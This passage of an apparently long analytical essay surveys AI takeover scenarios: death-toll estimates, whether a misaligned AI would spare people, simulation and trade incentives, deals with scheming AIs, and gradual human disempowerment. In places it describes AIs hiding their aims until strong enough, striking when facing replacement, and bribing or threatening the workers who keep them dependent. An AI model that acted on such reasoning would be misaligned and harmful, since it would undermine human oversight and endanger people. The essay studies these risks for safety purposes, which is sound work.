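| Violence to win or keep power | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

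The figures for violence apply to cases where industry doesn't kill everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, and Greenblatt's total is about 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points to the expected toll and brings it to about half of everyone alive.

He doesn't show how he gets 35 per cent, but it fits his other numbers. If we leave out the cases where everyone dies, industry kills about 16 per cent of people on average and violence about 21 per cent. If the two are independent, about 66 per cent of people survive both (0.84 × 0.79), so about 34 per cent die before counting AIs that want people dead.

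Much of this depends on the 85 per cent. In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to devote more than one part in ten billion of their resources to keeping people alive at roughly 35 per cent. He put the chance that outsiders would offer them enough in return for doing so at 75 per cent, provided that the AIs cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent. Without the outsiders, only the 35 per cent would remain, and industry would kill a large share of people in about 70 per cent of takeovers, after allowing for haste, rivalry and neglect. Another of his readers put the chance of even slight concern, including concern secured by outsiders' offers, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

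Greenblatt has become somewhat less optimistic. In the same comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 per cent.

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from violence is hard to check. He notes that human coups usually kill a small share of the population, and that an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. Readers object that a self-sufficient AI, unlike a coup leader, doesn't need people to rule over. One reader worries that an AI with a few working robots could start a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt thinks a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

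Christiano also estimates about 50 per cent, but for the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people, whereas Greenblatt estimates the average share of people who would die.

### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

Responding to Greenblatt's estimate, John-Clark Levin thinks the outcome would probably be either relatively few deaths or extinction. People who saw that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans would fight back desperately. Either they would stop it early, or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Billions would die while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough to avoid killing people on purpose but too little to mind killing them by accident.

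He also argues that societies hold up under attack until their defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares this to airline accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers without killing them all.

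This comparison is weaker than it looks, since everyone on a plane suffers the same impact, while eight billion people are scattered across a planet. The argument about fighting back is better, although it applies less to an AI that moves people into shelters before the damage begins. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. He says that when current systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and that an AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests.

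Overall, Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that everyone dies or only a tiny fraction survive in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures in which no takeover happens, so his 29 per cent is not comparable with Greenblatt's 25.

Levin's figure for deaths if there is a takeover is 89 per cent, well above Greenblatt's 50. We get it by assuming that every takeover falls in either the 29 per cent group, where nearly everyone dies, or the 8 per cent middle group. Near-total death then accounts for 78 per cent of takeovers (29 of the combined 37), and the middle group adds another 11 points if those takeovers kill half of humanity on average. This assumption excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which his own argument allows.

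### What slight concern might buy

Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that cared slightly about humanity would probably satisfy that concern with something other than living people. He compares this to how people might preserve nature. Given enough power, they would probably remove parasites and suffering, leaving a version of nature that suited them. An AI might likewise produce an altered copy of humanity that it liked better than the original.

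*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives further examples, using an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Soares and Yudkowsky use these examples to show how many ways there are to care slightly, and they don't predict any of them.

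Christiano returns to this point in a comment on another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He says people care a little about what actual cows want, not just about having cow-shaped things around. He adds that most people would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated the help. Soares replies that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but he would rather spend it on helping the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship, which the fish might not see as a favour.

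Unlike the fish in Soares's plan, people could tell an AI that they didn't want to be replaced. This helps if the AI's concern includes respect for what people say they want. Christiano thinks that is a natural form for concern to take, since trying to respect someone's wishes usually involves letting them make their own decisions. Soares thinks it is one of a great many forms concern could take.

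An AI that acted on its smallest preferences might also act on nasty ones. A reader asks why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, and says he might prefer a quick death to taking that risk. Christiano accepts that an AI could care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He claims only that it probably wouldn't be so indifferent that it killed them for their atoms.

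### Aliens who would pay

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive to trade to aliens who did, whom it could meet as it spread through space. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance of finding such a buyer, and that keeping people alive would delay it by a month, losing it one part in 60 billion of its resources. The buyer would then have to offer more than one part in 600 million of those resources to make the delay worthwhile.

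For this to work, there have to be rich aliens within reach who care about humans in particular, since general kindness might not be enough. One of Greenblatt's readers argues that the aliens would have to regret humanity's absence even if a trillion happy creatures of some other kind existed instead. The AI would also have to take the possibility of such aliens seriously before its industry had killed everyone, long before it could meet any.

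Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings. That would be cheaper than looking after people, and recordings might attract more buyers, including collectors and scientists who didn't care whether the recorded people were conscious. Greenblatt says it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something almost as bad for people as killing them. But a buyer would have to pay extra for people who had been kept alive, and one who could restore people from recordings might see no reason to pay more.

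### Deals with people who kept control

An acausal trade is a supposed exchange between agents who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Suppose a distant civilisation much like ours keeps control of its AI and becomes enormously rich. It wants to save people on worlds where the AI took over, but it can't reach them. It could still make some paperclips at home if it predicted that a paperclip-making AI elsewhere would spare its own makers in return. If that AI predicts the offer, it gets more paperclips in total by sparing its makers.

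Such a trade requires civilisations that succeeded where ours failed, and an AI that cares about paperclips it will never see. Each side must also predict the other well enough to know whether they have a deal, since neither can ever check.

Soares has several doubts about this, which Matolcsi quotes and answers. One is that there may be too few winners. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, chance events split the world into branches, and people may have kept control in some of them. But if humanity needed 75 lucky coin flips to win from here, only about one branch in 4 × 10^22 would win. Ord's figures imply about 1.5 × 10^21 stars within reach of each winner. Even if the winners gave away everything, they could offer only about a twenty-fifth of a star for each world that lost.

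Matolcsi replies that the count can include civilisations that were similar to ours 200 years ago and then made better choices, since they could also offer resources to spare people. Soares also objects that the winners wouldn't know whether the losers' AIs wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks, and might prefer to spend their wealth at home. Matolcsi thinks plenty of people would give up a few planets to save a world like their own, and says he would.

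### The chance that it is only a test

Matolcsi's own proposal doesn't require guessing what the AI wants. He suggests that if people keep control of a superintelligence, they should use a little of their wealth to run many convincing simulations of worlds like ours on the verge of building one. When a misaligned AI took over a simulated world, the people running the simulation would watch what it did. If it left the simulated people free on Earth and altered itself so that it could never harm them, those running the simulation would give it ten real planets. If it harmed them, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before committing itself, it would get at most a computer to run on.

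A misaligned AI in the real world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests. If the chance that it is in a test is p, sparing Earth gains it ten planets with probability p and costs it one planet with probability 1 − p. Sparing people is the better bet if

10p > 1 − p

which means that p must be more than 1 in 11.

The value of p depends on how many civilisations keep control of their AI and how many simulations each of them runs. Suppose one civilisation in 1,000 keeps control and then runs 100 simulations. For every 1,000 civilisations, there would be 100 simulated takeovers and 999 real ones, so p would be about 1 in 11. With 1,000 simulations each, p would be about a half. But if only one civilisation in 4 × 10^22 kept control, as in the example with 75 coin flips, it would have to run about 4 × 10^21 simulations to make p 1 in 11. That is more than one simulation for every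 star it could reach.

The winners would also have to offer more if the AI minded the delay more than the loss of a planet. Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay might deprive an AI of up to one part in a hundred million of its resources if rival aliens are expanding towards us. He thinks enough people would want to save their friends and families that the winners would offer one part in ten million.

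Soares accepts that some copies of us may be in simulations, but he sees no particular reason to expect the simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans, since there could be many kinds of simulators with different aims. Matolcsi answers that an AI wondering who would simulate this moment in history should think first of humanity's own descendants, some of whom would be friendly to humans. He published the proposal partly so that an AI might read it and take the possibility seriously.

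The offer also works only if the simulations are good enough to fool the AI, the winners keep their promise, and the AI wants something they are willing to give. The AI must also be willing to give up a real planet because of an argument about hypothetical ones. Matolcsi lists most of these problems and admits that the offer would do little to prevent killing during the takeover. He would reduce the AI's reward for each person it killed, but an AI in the real world would be competing for the whole universe, and a few planets wouldn't matter much in comparison.

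### How will its own successor treat it?

One of Van Belle's principles is that a superintelligence would treat people as it hoped its own successor would treat it, which requires neither aliens nor simulations. Van Belle calls this version of the golden rule "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity, because the successor would have its own successor to think about.

The rule gives a selfish AI a reason to spare people only if the AI expects a successor that it can't control. An AI that designed its own replacement could give it the same goals and wouldn't need its mercy. The successor would also have to find out how the AI had treated people, and behave differently as a result. If the successor cared only about whether the older AI was still useful, it would ignore that AI's past kindness to people, just as the older AI ignored people's past service.

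People are now in roughly the position Van Belle describes. Many expect machines to surpass humanity within decades, but few have stopped eating meat to set those machines a good example. That may be because they don't believe the machines would reward it, and a superintelligence could have the same doubt about its successor. The rule might still appeal to an AI that already cared about fairness, but then its own values would be protecting people.

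### Alive but powerless

Surviving a takeover could mean many things. Greenblatt counts people in shelters on a ruined planet as survivors, along with people who agreed to be uploaded or would be content with it after thinking it over. He counts someone as dead if an AI altered them beyond recognition against their will, or stored a copy of their brain and never ran it. Soares doesn't rule out humanity ending up in an alien zoo or on an asteroid that the AI had turned into a computer.

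An AI would lose very little by giving people space. If it had already accepted a month's delay that lost it 25 billion stars, letting people keep one star would add almost nothing to the loss. Freedom is harder to grant, because people who could do as they liked might build a rival AI. Under Matolcsi's offer, the AI would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, but it would also prevent them from building another dangerous AI or wiping themselves out. They could raise children and govern their own towns, but they would have no say in what happened beyond Earth and no way to hold the AI to its commitment.

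Christiano thinks a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't kill billions of people, because it would be a serious decision that humanity could never reverse. One of Greenblatt's readers expects that many religious people would rather die, especially if it didn't hurt much, than survive by having an AI upload them and trade them to aliens to be kept in a zoo.

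## What can people secure while they are still needed?

People will have the most leverage while powerful AI systems still need them to make chips and keep the power on. They could use that time to get promises or useful work from an AI, or try to keep it dependent on them.

As with present models, an AI's good behaviour while it still needs people is weak evidence of what it will do later, because it has a reason to cooperate whatever its aims. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, apply this reasoning to an AI that wants to preserve itself. They write that people and the AI might both gain from a deal while the AI is too weak to overpower people, but they expect the deal to hold only until the AI can take over. Until then, the AI would have reason to hide its aims.

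Bengio and his co-authors compare two relationships between species. A predator starves if it hunts its prey to extinction, but an invasive species that lives the same way as a native one doesn't need the native species. Companies design AI systems to do people's jobs, which makes the systems more like the invasive species.

People would learn more from a test if the AI thought it had nothing to gain by waiting. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI that expects a newer version to replace it might act against people at once, even if it would probably fail. Developers could stage such a replacement on an isolated computer. In the earlier example, passing a test raised the chance that an AI cared about people only from 50 to 52 per cent, because an indifferent AI would usually pass too. If the threat of replacement meant that an indifferent AI passed only 60 per cent of the time, the chance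 would rise to 62 per cent. But if the AI recognised the test, passing would again be very weak evidence that it cared.

### A promise to pay later

Suppose an AI could eventually control resources worth 1,000 with people's help, but only 200 without it. It promises people 100 in return for help that costs them 20. If it pays, it keeps 900 and people gain 80, so both sides are better off. But once it no longer needs their help, it can keep all 1,000 by not paying. People foresee this and refuse to help, which leaves the AI with 200. The AI would be willing to bind itself to pay, but it has no way to do so.

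This is a commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon used it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why rational governments sometimes fight. Both sides should prefer some peaceful split to a destructive war, as in Salib and Goldstein's example, but they may fight anyway if one side is growing stronger and can't commit to leaving the other its share. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies this to AIs and people.

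Imagine that people and an AI are dividing resources that yield 100 units a year. Each side values a unit received next year at 0.9 of a unit received this year. The winner of a war would get the full yield from then on, which is worth 1,000 units. If people fought this year, they would have a 90 per cent chance of winning but would lose 100 units in the fighting, so war is worth 800 to them. A lasting peace that gave them 85 units a year would be worth 850. The AI would get the other 15 units a year, worth 150, compared with at most 100 from a war.

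But from next year, the AI would have an 80 per cent chance of winning. War would then be worth only 100 to people, so they would accept as little as 10 units a year, and the AI would have no reason to leave them more. Even if the AI gave people all 100 units this year, peace would be worth only 190 to them. They would therefore do better by fighting now, although both sides would have preferred the lasting peace.

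In Fearon's model, the weakening side attacks if

d × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − d)²

where d is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the stronger-growing side's chances of winning now and later, and c is what the war costs the weakening side, measured in years of total resources. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.62 and the right-hand side is 0.01. The sides understand each other perfectly, and people need not fear a future attack. They fight to avoid the terms they would have to accept later. "Fighting" could mean simply switching the AI off, which would be much easier before it became strong.

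Fearon notes that a rising power could avoid an attack by limiting its own strength. Goldstein therefore recommends capping improvements in AI abilities. If a cap kept the AI's chance of winning at 12 per cent, peace could be worth up to 802 to people, just enough to prevent a war. But an AI may want self-improvement more than anything else people could offer. Any compromise that let it improve a little would also make it more powerful, as would an agreement to remove its off switch. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis.

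Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. A far stronger AI might lose so little by fighting that it would have no reason to bargain.

### What could make the AI pay?

In the first example, the AI saves 100 by breaking its promise. It will pay only if not paying would make it lose more than 100 in some other way.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence is unlikely to value keeping promises for its own sake. People evolved a dislike of cheating because they dealt with the same neighbours again and again, and an instinct was easier to evolve than a calculation about reputation. Training an AI might never produce that instinct, or might produce a distorted form. A weaker AI could also make a sincere promise and then grow into one that didn't feel bound by it, just as few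 adults feel bound by what they promised at age four.

The page accepts that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep deals, but expects this to fail as they become superintelligent. The less people ask for, the weaker an AI's honour can be and still hold. An AI that would give up at most 1 unit to keep its word would break a promise to give up 100, but it would keep a promise to leave Earth its tiny share of the Sun's light. People might therefore get more by asking for very little.

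Other AIs could enforce the promise if they were strong enough and had a reason to. But suppose five equally powerful AIs each owe people 100 units of resources. If they enforce one another's promises, each has to hand over its 100 units, so all five keep more by letting one another break them. An AI that served people would be a better enforcer, but people would first have to build one they could trust.

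Reputation deters betrayal when the injured party, or someone who identifies with them, will be around for the next deal. Fearon illustrates its limits with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because the victim would be dead. If an AI betrayed people, other AIs might still hear about it, but they could treat people as a special case. Similarly, a used-car dealer may be honest with mechanics, who can tell whether a car works, and cheat everyone else.

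People would face the same difficulty as the dealer's other customers. In the first example, they should help if they think the AI is more than 20 per cent likely to keep its promise, since they would be risking 20 to get 100. But an AI that broke its promise might also take everything they already owned. If that was worth 500, they would need to be about 87 per cent confident that it would keep its promise. An honest AI can't give them that confidence just by promising, because a dishonest one would say the same thing.

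Two superintelligences might solve the problem by reading each other's code. Researchers at MIRI wrote a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. People can't yet read an AI's mind well enough to know what it would do as a superintelligence. The AI could offer them tools for checking, but they would have to trust the tools. If people learned to verify an AI's future behaviour without its help, they could use the same knowledge to avoid building a dangerous one.

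### Getting the work before making the payment

People can avoid relying on an AI's promise by having it do its part first. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with misaligned AIs that hide their aims but are too weak to take over. Such an AI might reveal its misalignment, report security flaws or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, people would give money to a foundation representing the AI's interests, with most of the money held in escrow until they could check that the AI had kept its side of the deal.

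An early AI might accept a deal with people because it would otherwise expect more capable successors, with different aims, to replace it. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of seizing resources worth 1,000, so that trying is worth 10 on average. If people offer it 20 and it thinks they are 60 per cent likely to keep their word, the offer is worth 12. Once its chance of success reaches 50 per cent, an offer would have to be worth at least 500 on average.

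This arrangement leaves people with the commitment problem, because the AI has to trust them to pay. People could also use what the AI reveals against it, and the AI might not remember the negotiation afterwards. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can finish and check soon, so that less depends on people's long-term promises.

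Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* estimates that paying some misaligned AIs about 10 cents a day could be enough to make them cooperate, if they strongly preferred a safe gain to a gamble. Suppose an AI's satisfaction is 1 − e^−x, where x is the number of dimes it receives each day. One dime a day gives it a satisfaction of 0.63, and owning the world gives it almost 1. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it would prefer the daily dime to any attempt with less than a 63 per cent chance of success. Five dimes a day would raise that threshold to 99.3 per cent.

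Even this AI would prefer a takeover that was certain to succeed, but it would gain so little by then that a slight concern for people, or for keeping its word, could stop it. Developers would have to give the AI this aversion to risk and make sure it lasted.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. Two groups with equal chances of controlling a superintelligence might agree that the winner will give the loser a tenth of what it gains. Once they know who has won, the winner has no reason to sign. Early agreements could therefore protect people from one another as well as from an AI, although the winner would still have to honour them.

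### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose their bargaining power even if no AI broke a promise or seized control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. That reason weakens as employers and governments replace people with AI.

Cafés sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they work. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work, more of the money would go to the owners of AI systems, or to the systems themselves, and businesses would increasingly serve those owners and systems. People might still get richer for a while, but AI companies might later outbid them for land and energy, as described in the earlier discussion of wages.

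Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose workers pay 80 of a government's 100 units of revenue, so a general strike would cost it 80 per cent of its income. If AI companies later pay 720 and workers still pay 80, the strike would cost it about 10 per cent. The workers would contribute as much as before but have much less influence. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines that replace them might obey.

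Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could keep spreading such a belief even without healthy human followers.

Governments could tax AI and share the money, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose their influence this way even if each AI system did what its user asked, because every company and government would have its own reasons to replace people.

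In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this future to countries that depend on oil or mineral revenue. Most governments gain from educating their citizens, since skilled workers pay more tax. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to build schools. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to educate people even more than oil does, because oil wells still need some workers and eventually run dry.

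But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

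These cases show that a government may look after people whose work it doesn't need, but they don't show that it would do so under a superintelligence. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its officials and voters still run the country. Eibl and Hertog argue that threats of revolt encouraged Oman's rulers to provide welfare, but Drago and Laine argue that rulers with advanced AI could detect and suppress revolts and later withdraw the welfare. These cases therefore give people a reason to strengthen democratic institutions while their work is still needed.

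*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress would continue while people lost power. This objection matters most while AI systems still depend on people. If mass unemployment led to unrest, investors might stop paying for data centres and workers might stop maintaining them. AI systems would then lose the support they needed to replace everyone else. But the objection is weaker if people lose influence while their incomes are still rising, since they would have less reason to revolt.

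### Keeping people necessary on purpose

Governments could try to prolong AI's dependence on people by reserving certain work for them. They might allow only human crews to restart power stations, service chip-making machines or install new chips. They could also require human approval for large purchases, or stop AI systems from owning land and factories. Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership, and taxes on AI to subsidise human participation.

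A law that requires a human signature makes an AI depend on people only while someone can enforce it. If robots can already do the work, a superintelligence that took over could ignore the law. To keep it physically dependent, people would have to avoid building machines that could do the jobs reserved for humans, and prevent anyone else from building them.

How quickly a refusal to work would take effect also matters. If a fifth of an AI's chips failed each year and people refused to replace them, it would still have about half of them after three years. It might use that time to build robots that could make more chips. If people refused to run power stations, the AI could be stopped within days, unless it had its own supply. But a blackout would also shut down hospitals and water pumps, so people might be unwilling to carry out the threat.

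Companies would have reasons to cheat. Suppose a company could save $30 million a year by secretly automating a reserved job, with a 20 per cent chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $20 million, so cheating pays. At those odds, the fine would have to be more than $150 million to deter it. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that, in general, the more value is lost because of a restriction, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

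Countries would face similar pressure. A country that reserved jobs for people might grow by 5 per cent a year while a rival that automated everything grew by 10 per cent. If their economies started at the same size, the rival's would be about two and a half times as large after 20 years. An international agreement could prevent this, but each government would need to know that the others were complying. Kulveit and his co-authors expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

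Drago and Laine prefer developing technologies that keep people relevant. This would reduce the incentive to cheat, because employers would want the workers. The approach would work only as long as people with better tools could compete with machines working alone.

Reserved jobs would also protect people less if an AI needed only the few thousand workers that Cotra and Lee disagree about, since it could bribe or threaten them individually. Paying 40 million workers $1 million each per year would cost $40 trillion, but paying 5,000 workers the same amount would cost $5 billion. For unskilled work, the AI would need only one willing person in every 1.6 million. It could also threaten workers' families, or offer to protect them from whatever it planned for everyone else.

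Requiring many people to agree would make bribery harder. Suppose 100 operators can restart a power grid, and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving in to an AI. If any one of them can restart it alone, the AI has a 99 per cent chance of finding someone who will. If 50 have to agree, it has almost no chance, provided they decide independently. But they may not if the AI can frighten them all at once, for instance by threatening to cut off their city's water.

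## What part would people have under a superintelligence that served them?

Suppose developers build a superintelligence that does what people want. Machines do every job better than people could, so people are no use to the system, but it values them highly for their own sake and keeps them safe. People could still set its aims, have the final say over what it does, own it, or simply benefit from it.

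These roles can belong to different people. When an orphan inherits a trust fund, she benefits from the money even if she is bad at investing, because a trustee legally owns it and decides how to invest it. The trust's aims come from the will of her grandmother, who may have died years ago.

### What keeps each role going

People would continue to set a superintelligence's aims only if it were designed to follow their current wishes. Suppose 60 per cent of a town's residents want a dam when developers build the AI, but only 30 per cent do 20 years later. An AI that followed their current wishes would cancel the dam, while one that relied on a record of their original wishes would build it, and the residents would have no further say. The first AI might predict the change of mind without asking anyone, in which case the residents would give it no new information, but their wishes would still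 determine which result counted as good.

Owners don't have to be useful either, since shareholders can collect dividends for decades after investing. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) expected voters to tax robot companies and share out the money as a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Robots would have no vote, and designers would build company law into the companies' software so that the companies had no desire to cheat. The safety of people's property would then depend on that software.

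Moravec also expected that companies competing for human customers would develop ever better models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". Those customers would also be the voters who set the companies' taxes.

Being a beneficiary requires the least of people, since even a baby or a cat can be one. But people who were only beneficiaries would depend entirely on the system continuing to care about them, and could do nothing if it stopped. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we're lucky, the machines might keep us as pets, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he would quite like that.

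### Why let the worse judge decide?

Having the final say is the hardest role to justify for people. Suppose a city's AI makes 100 decisions a year and gets 98 of them right, judged by goals the residents set. The city council overrules it 10 times, correcting one mistake and replacing nine good decisions with bad ones. The city ends up with 90 good decisions instead of 98, which is worse by the residents' own standard.

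One answer is that the standard leaves out the value people place on governing themselves. If the residents would give up eight good decisions a year to run their own city, they are no worse off with the council. How much they would give up depends on the decision. People might accept a worse park because they had planned it themselves, but few would accept a worse cancer treatment for that reason. Self-government is therefore a better reason for people to decide how they live together than to decide technical questions.

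The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks much more is at stake, because even a friendly superintelligence would leave people unfree. He draws on Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start tomorrow. Similarly, a superintelligence that could dismiss the council whenever it liked would be the city's master even if it never did so.

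A defender of friendly AI could reply that a kind master may change his mind, whereas a well-designed system might be incapable of disregarding people's interests. But citizens of a republic can rely on courts and elections instead of trusting their government's character. Courts and elections would constrain a superintelligence only if it cooperated. Any superintelligence would therefore struggle to meet Sparrow's standard, and accepting that standard means giving up whatever good a friendly one could do.

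Legitimacy is a separate reason for people to decide, and it matters most when they disagree about aims. If 55 per cent of residents want cheaper housing and 45 per cent want to keep the fields, the AI can predict how each plan would affect rents and skylarks, but it can't work out from that whose wishes should win. A vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result, since they had an equal say and may win next time. The AI might know in advance how everyone would vote, but its prediction wouldn't have the authority of a vote, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't put anyone in office.

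Voting has drawbacks too, since it is slow and majorities can choose badly or treat minorities unfairly. People can avoid some of these problems by delegating decisions, as many governments do when they leave interest rates to a central bank. They keep their authority as long as they can take the power back, but that might be difficult once nobody remembers how to do the work.

People might also keep a veto to guard against an unnoticed error. Suppose that keeping it means giving up 1 per cent of everything they could otherwise have. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI has a hidden flaw that would eventually ruin everything, and that people would catch it in time in 40 per cent of those cases. The veto then saves 2 per cent on average, so it is worth keeping. If the chance of a flaw were only 1 per cent, the veto would save 0.4 per cent on average and would not be worth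 keeping.

So this reason for human authority weakens as people gain confidence in the system, while self-government and legitimacy would matter even if the system were perfect. A veto also becomes less useful as people pay less attention, and an official who has approved 5,000 good plans in a row probably won't read the next one very carefully.

### Keeping AI as a tool

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre doubts that people could keep any real authority over a superintelligence. Even if it treated them well, he writes, the future would belong to it. He wants governments to prevent companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Companies could still build what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable but doesn't combine all three. An example would be a program that designs medicines better than any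 chemist but can't do anything else.

Aguirre wants governments to track the compute that companies use and set hard limits on how much can go into training and running a system. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm. He thinks governments could enforce the limits because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which could have the limits built in. He doesn't rule out more independent systems that act as wise benefactors, but he wants humanity as a whole to decide whether to build them, once it knows how to do so safely.

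Aguirre's proposal avoids the puzzle about authority by keeping people useful, because someone has to decide what to do with a tool. But tools may work more slowly than a system that runs everything itself. If a disease kills 600,000 people a year and a superintelligence could cure it five years sooner than people using tools, relying on the tools would mean 3 million more deaths. Aguirre argues that tools can deliver most of what people hope for from AI. He also warns that an aligned superintelligence could still leave a few companies or governments with enormous power over everyone else.

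Keeping AI as a tool has become harder since March 2025, when he wrote that autonomy lagged behind AI's other abilities. AI companies have since built agents that can finish some research tasks alone.

### Someone to answer for it

Pope Leo XIV offers another reason for people to stay in charge, which is that somebody has to be responsible for what happens. In an address to AI experts at the Vatican on 30 October 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he said that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave anyone they harmed facing a "faceless entity". Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, want AIs to be able to own property and sue.

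He also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He called for institutions to put such principles into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for people who are harmed. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, helped organise the day's meeting, according to RIIAL's *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*. But the pope was largely repeating what he had written in his encyclical in May.

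A person can be responsible for a machine's decisions even if the machine has better judgment, just as a minister answers for a department full of people who know more than she does. But informed control is a demanding requirement. If a superintelligence's defence plan ran to a million pages, no official could understand it in time, and signing it would be a formality. The system could limit itself to plans that people can follow, but they would then lose any advantages of the plans they can't.

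The argument also depends partly on what AI systems are. In *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, an extract from the encyclical, Leo XIV writes that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not bear responsibility for consequences. If a future system did have a conscience and could make amends for its mistakes, people might reasonably hold it responsible instead.

### Which activities would keep their point?

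People with no useful work would still need something to do. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology has solved practical problems and nobody needs to work. He distinguishes a shallow form of redundancy, in which machines do all the paid jobs and people spend their time on hobbies, family and exercise, from a deeper form in which many of those activities could lose their purpose too.

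In one of his examples, you would no longer need to run for your health if a pill could make you just as fit. You wouldn't need to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into your brain, and shopping for furniture would be a waste of time if an AI knew your taste better than you did. People could still do these things for pleasure, but they wouldn't need to do them for the results.

One way to sort activities is to ask whether you would be satisfied if a machine did them for you. A patient who wants to get better would be happy with a machine doctor. A golfer wouldn't be happy with a robot that dropped the ball into each hole, because she wants to get it there herself with a club. People still play chess for the same reason, even though computers play it better. Bostrom uses the term "artificial purposes" for goals that people take on for the sake of the activity, and a superintelligence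 couldn't make these goals pointless by being better at the activity.

Other activities would still matter because someone else wants a particular person to do them. A daughter may want her father to come to her wedding, and a robot would be no substitute, even a more charming one. If you promised your grandmother that you would tend her grave, hiring a gardener might not keep the promise. Parenting is partly like this. A machine might be better at changing nappies and teaching fractions, but a child who loves her parents wants them as well as good care.

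People would lose much of what they now find meaningful. A medical researcher may enjoy the puzzles, but she also wants to save patients who would otherwise die. After machines had cured every disease, she could still solve the puzzles, much as people do crosswords, but nobody's life would depend on it. It would be monstrous to have the AI leave one disease uncured so that she could work on it. Bostrom thinks a life without that kind of purpose could still be very good, since it could contain pleasure, rich experiences and absorbing activities. Someone who cares most about being needed might disagree.

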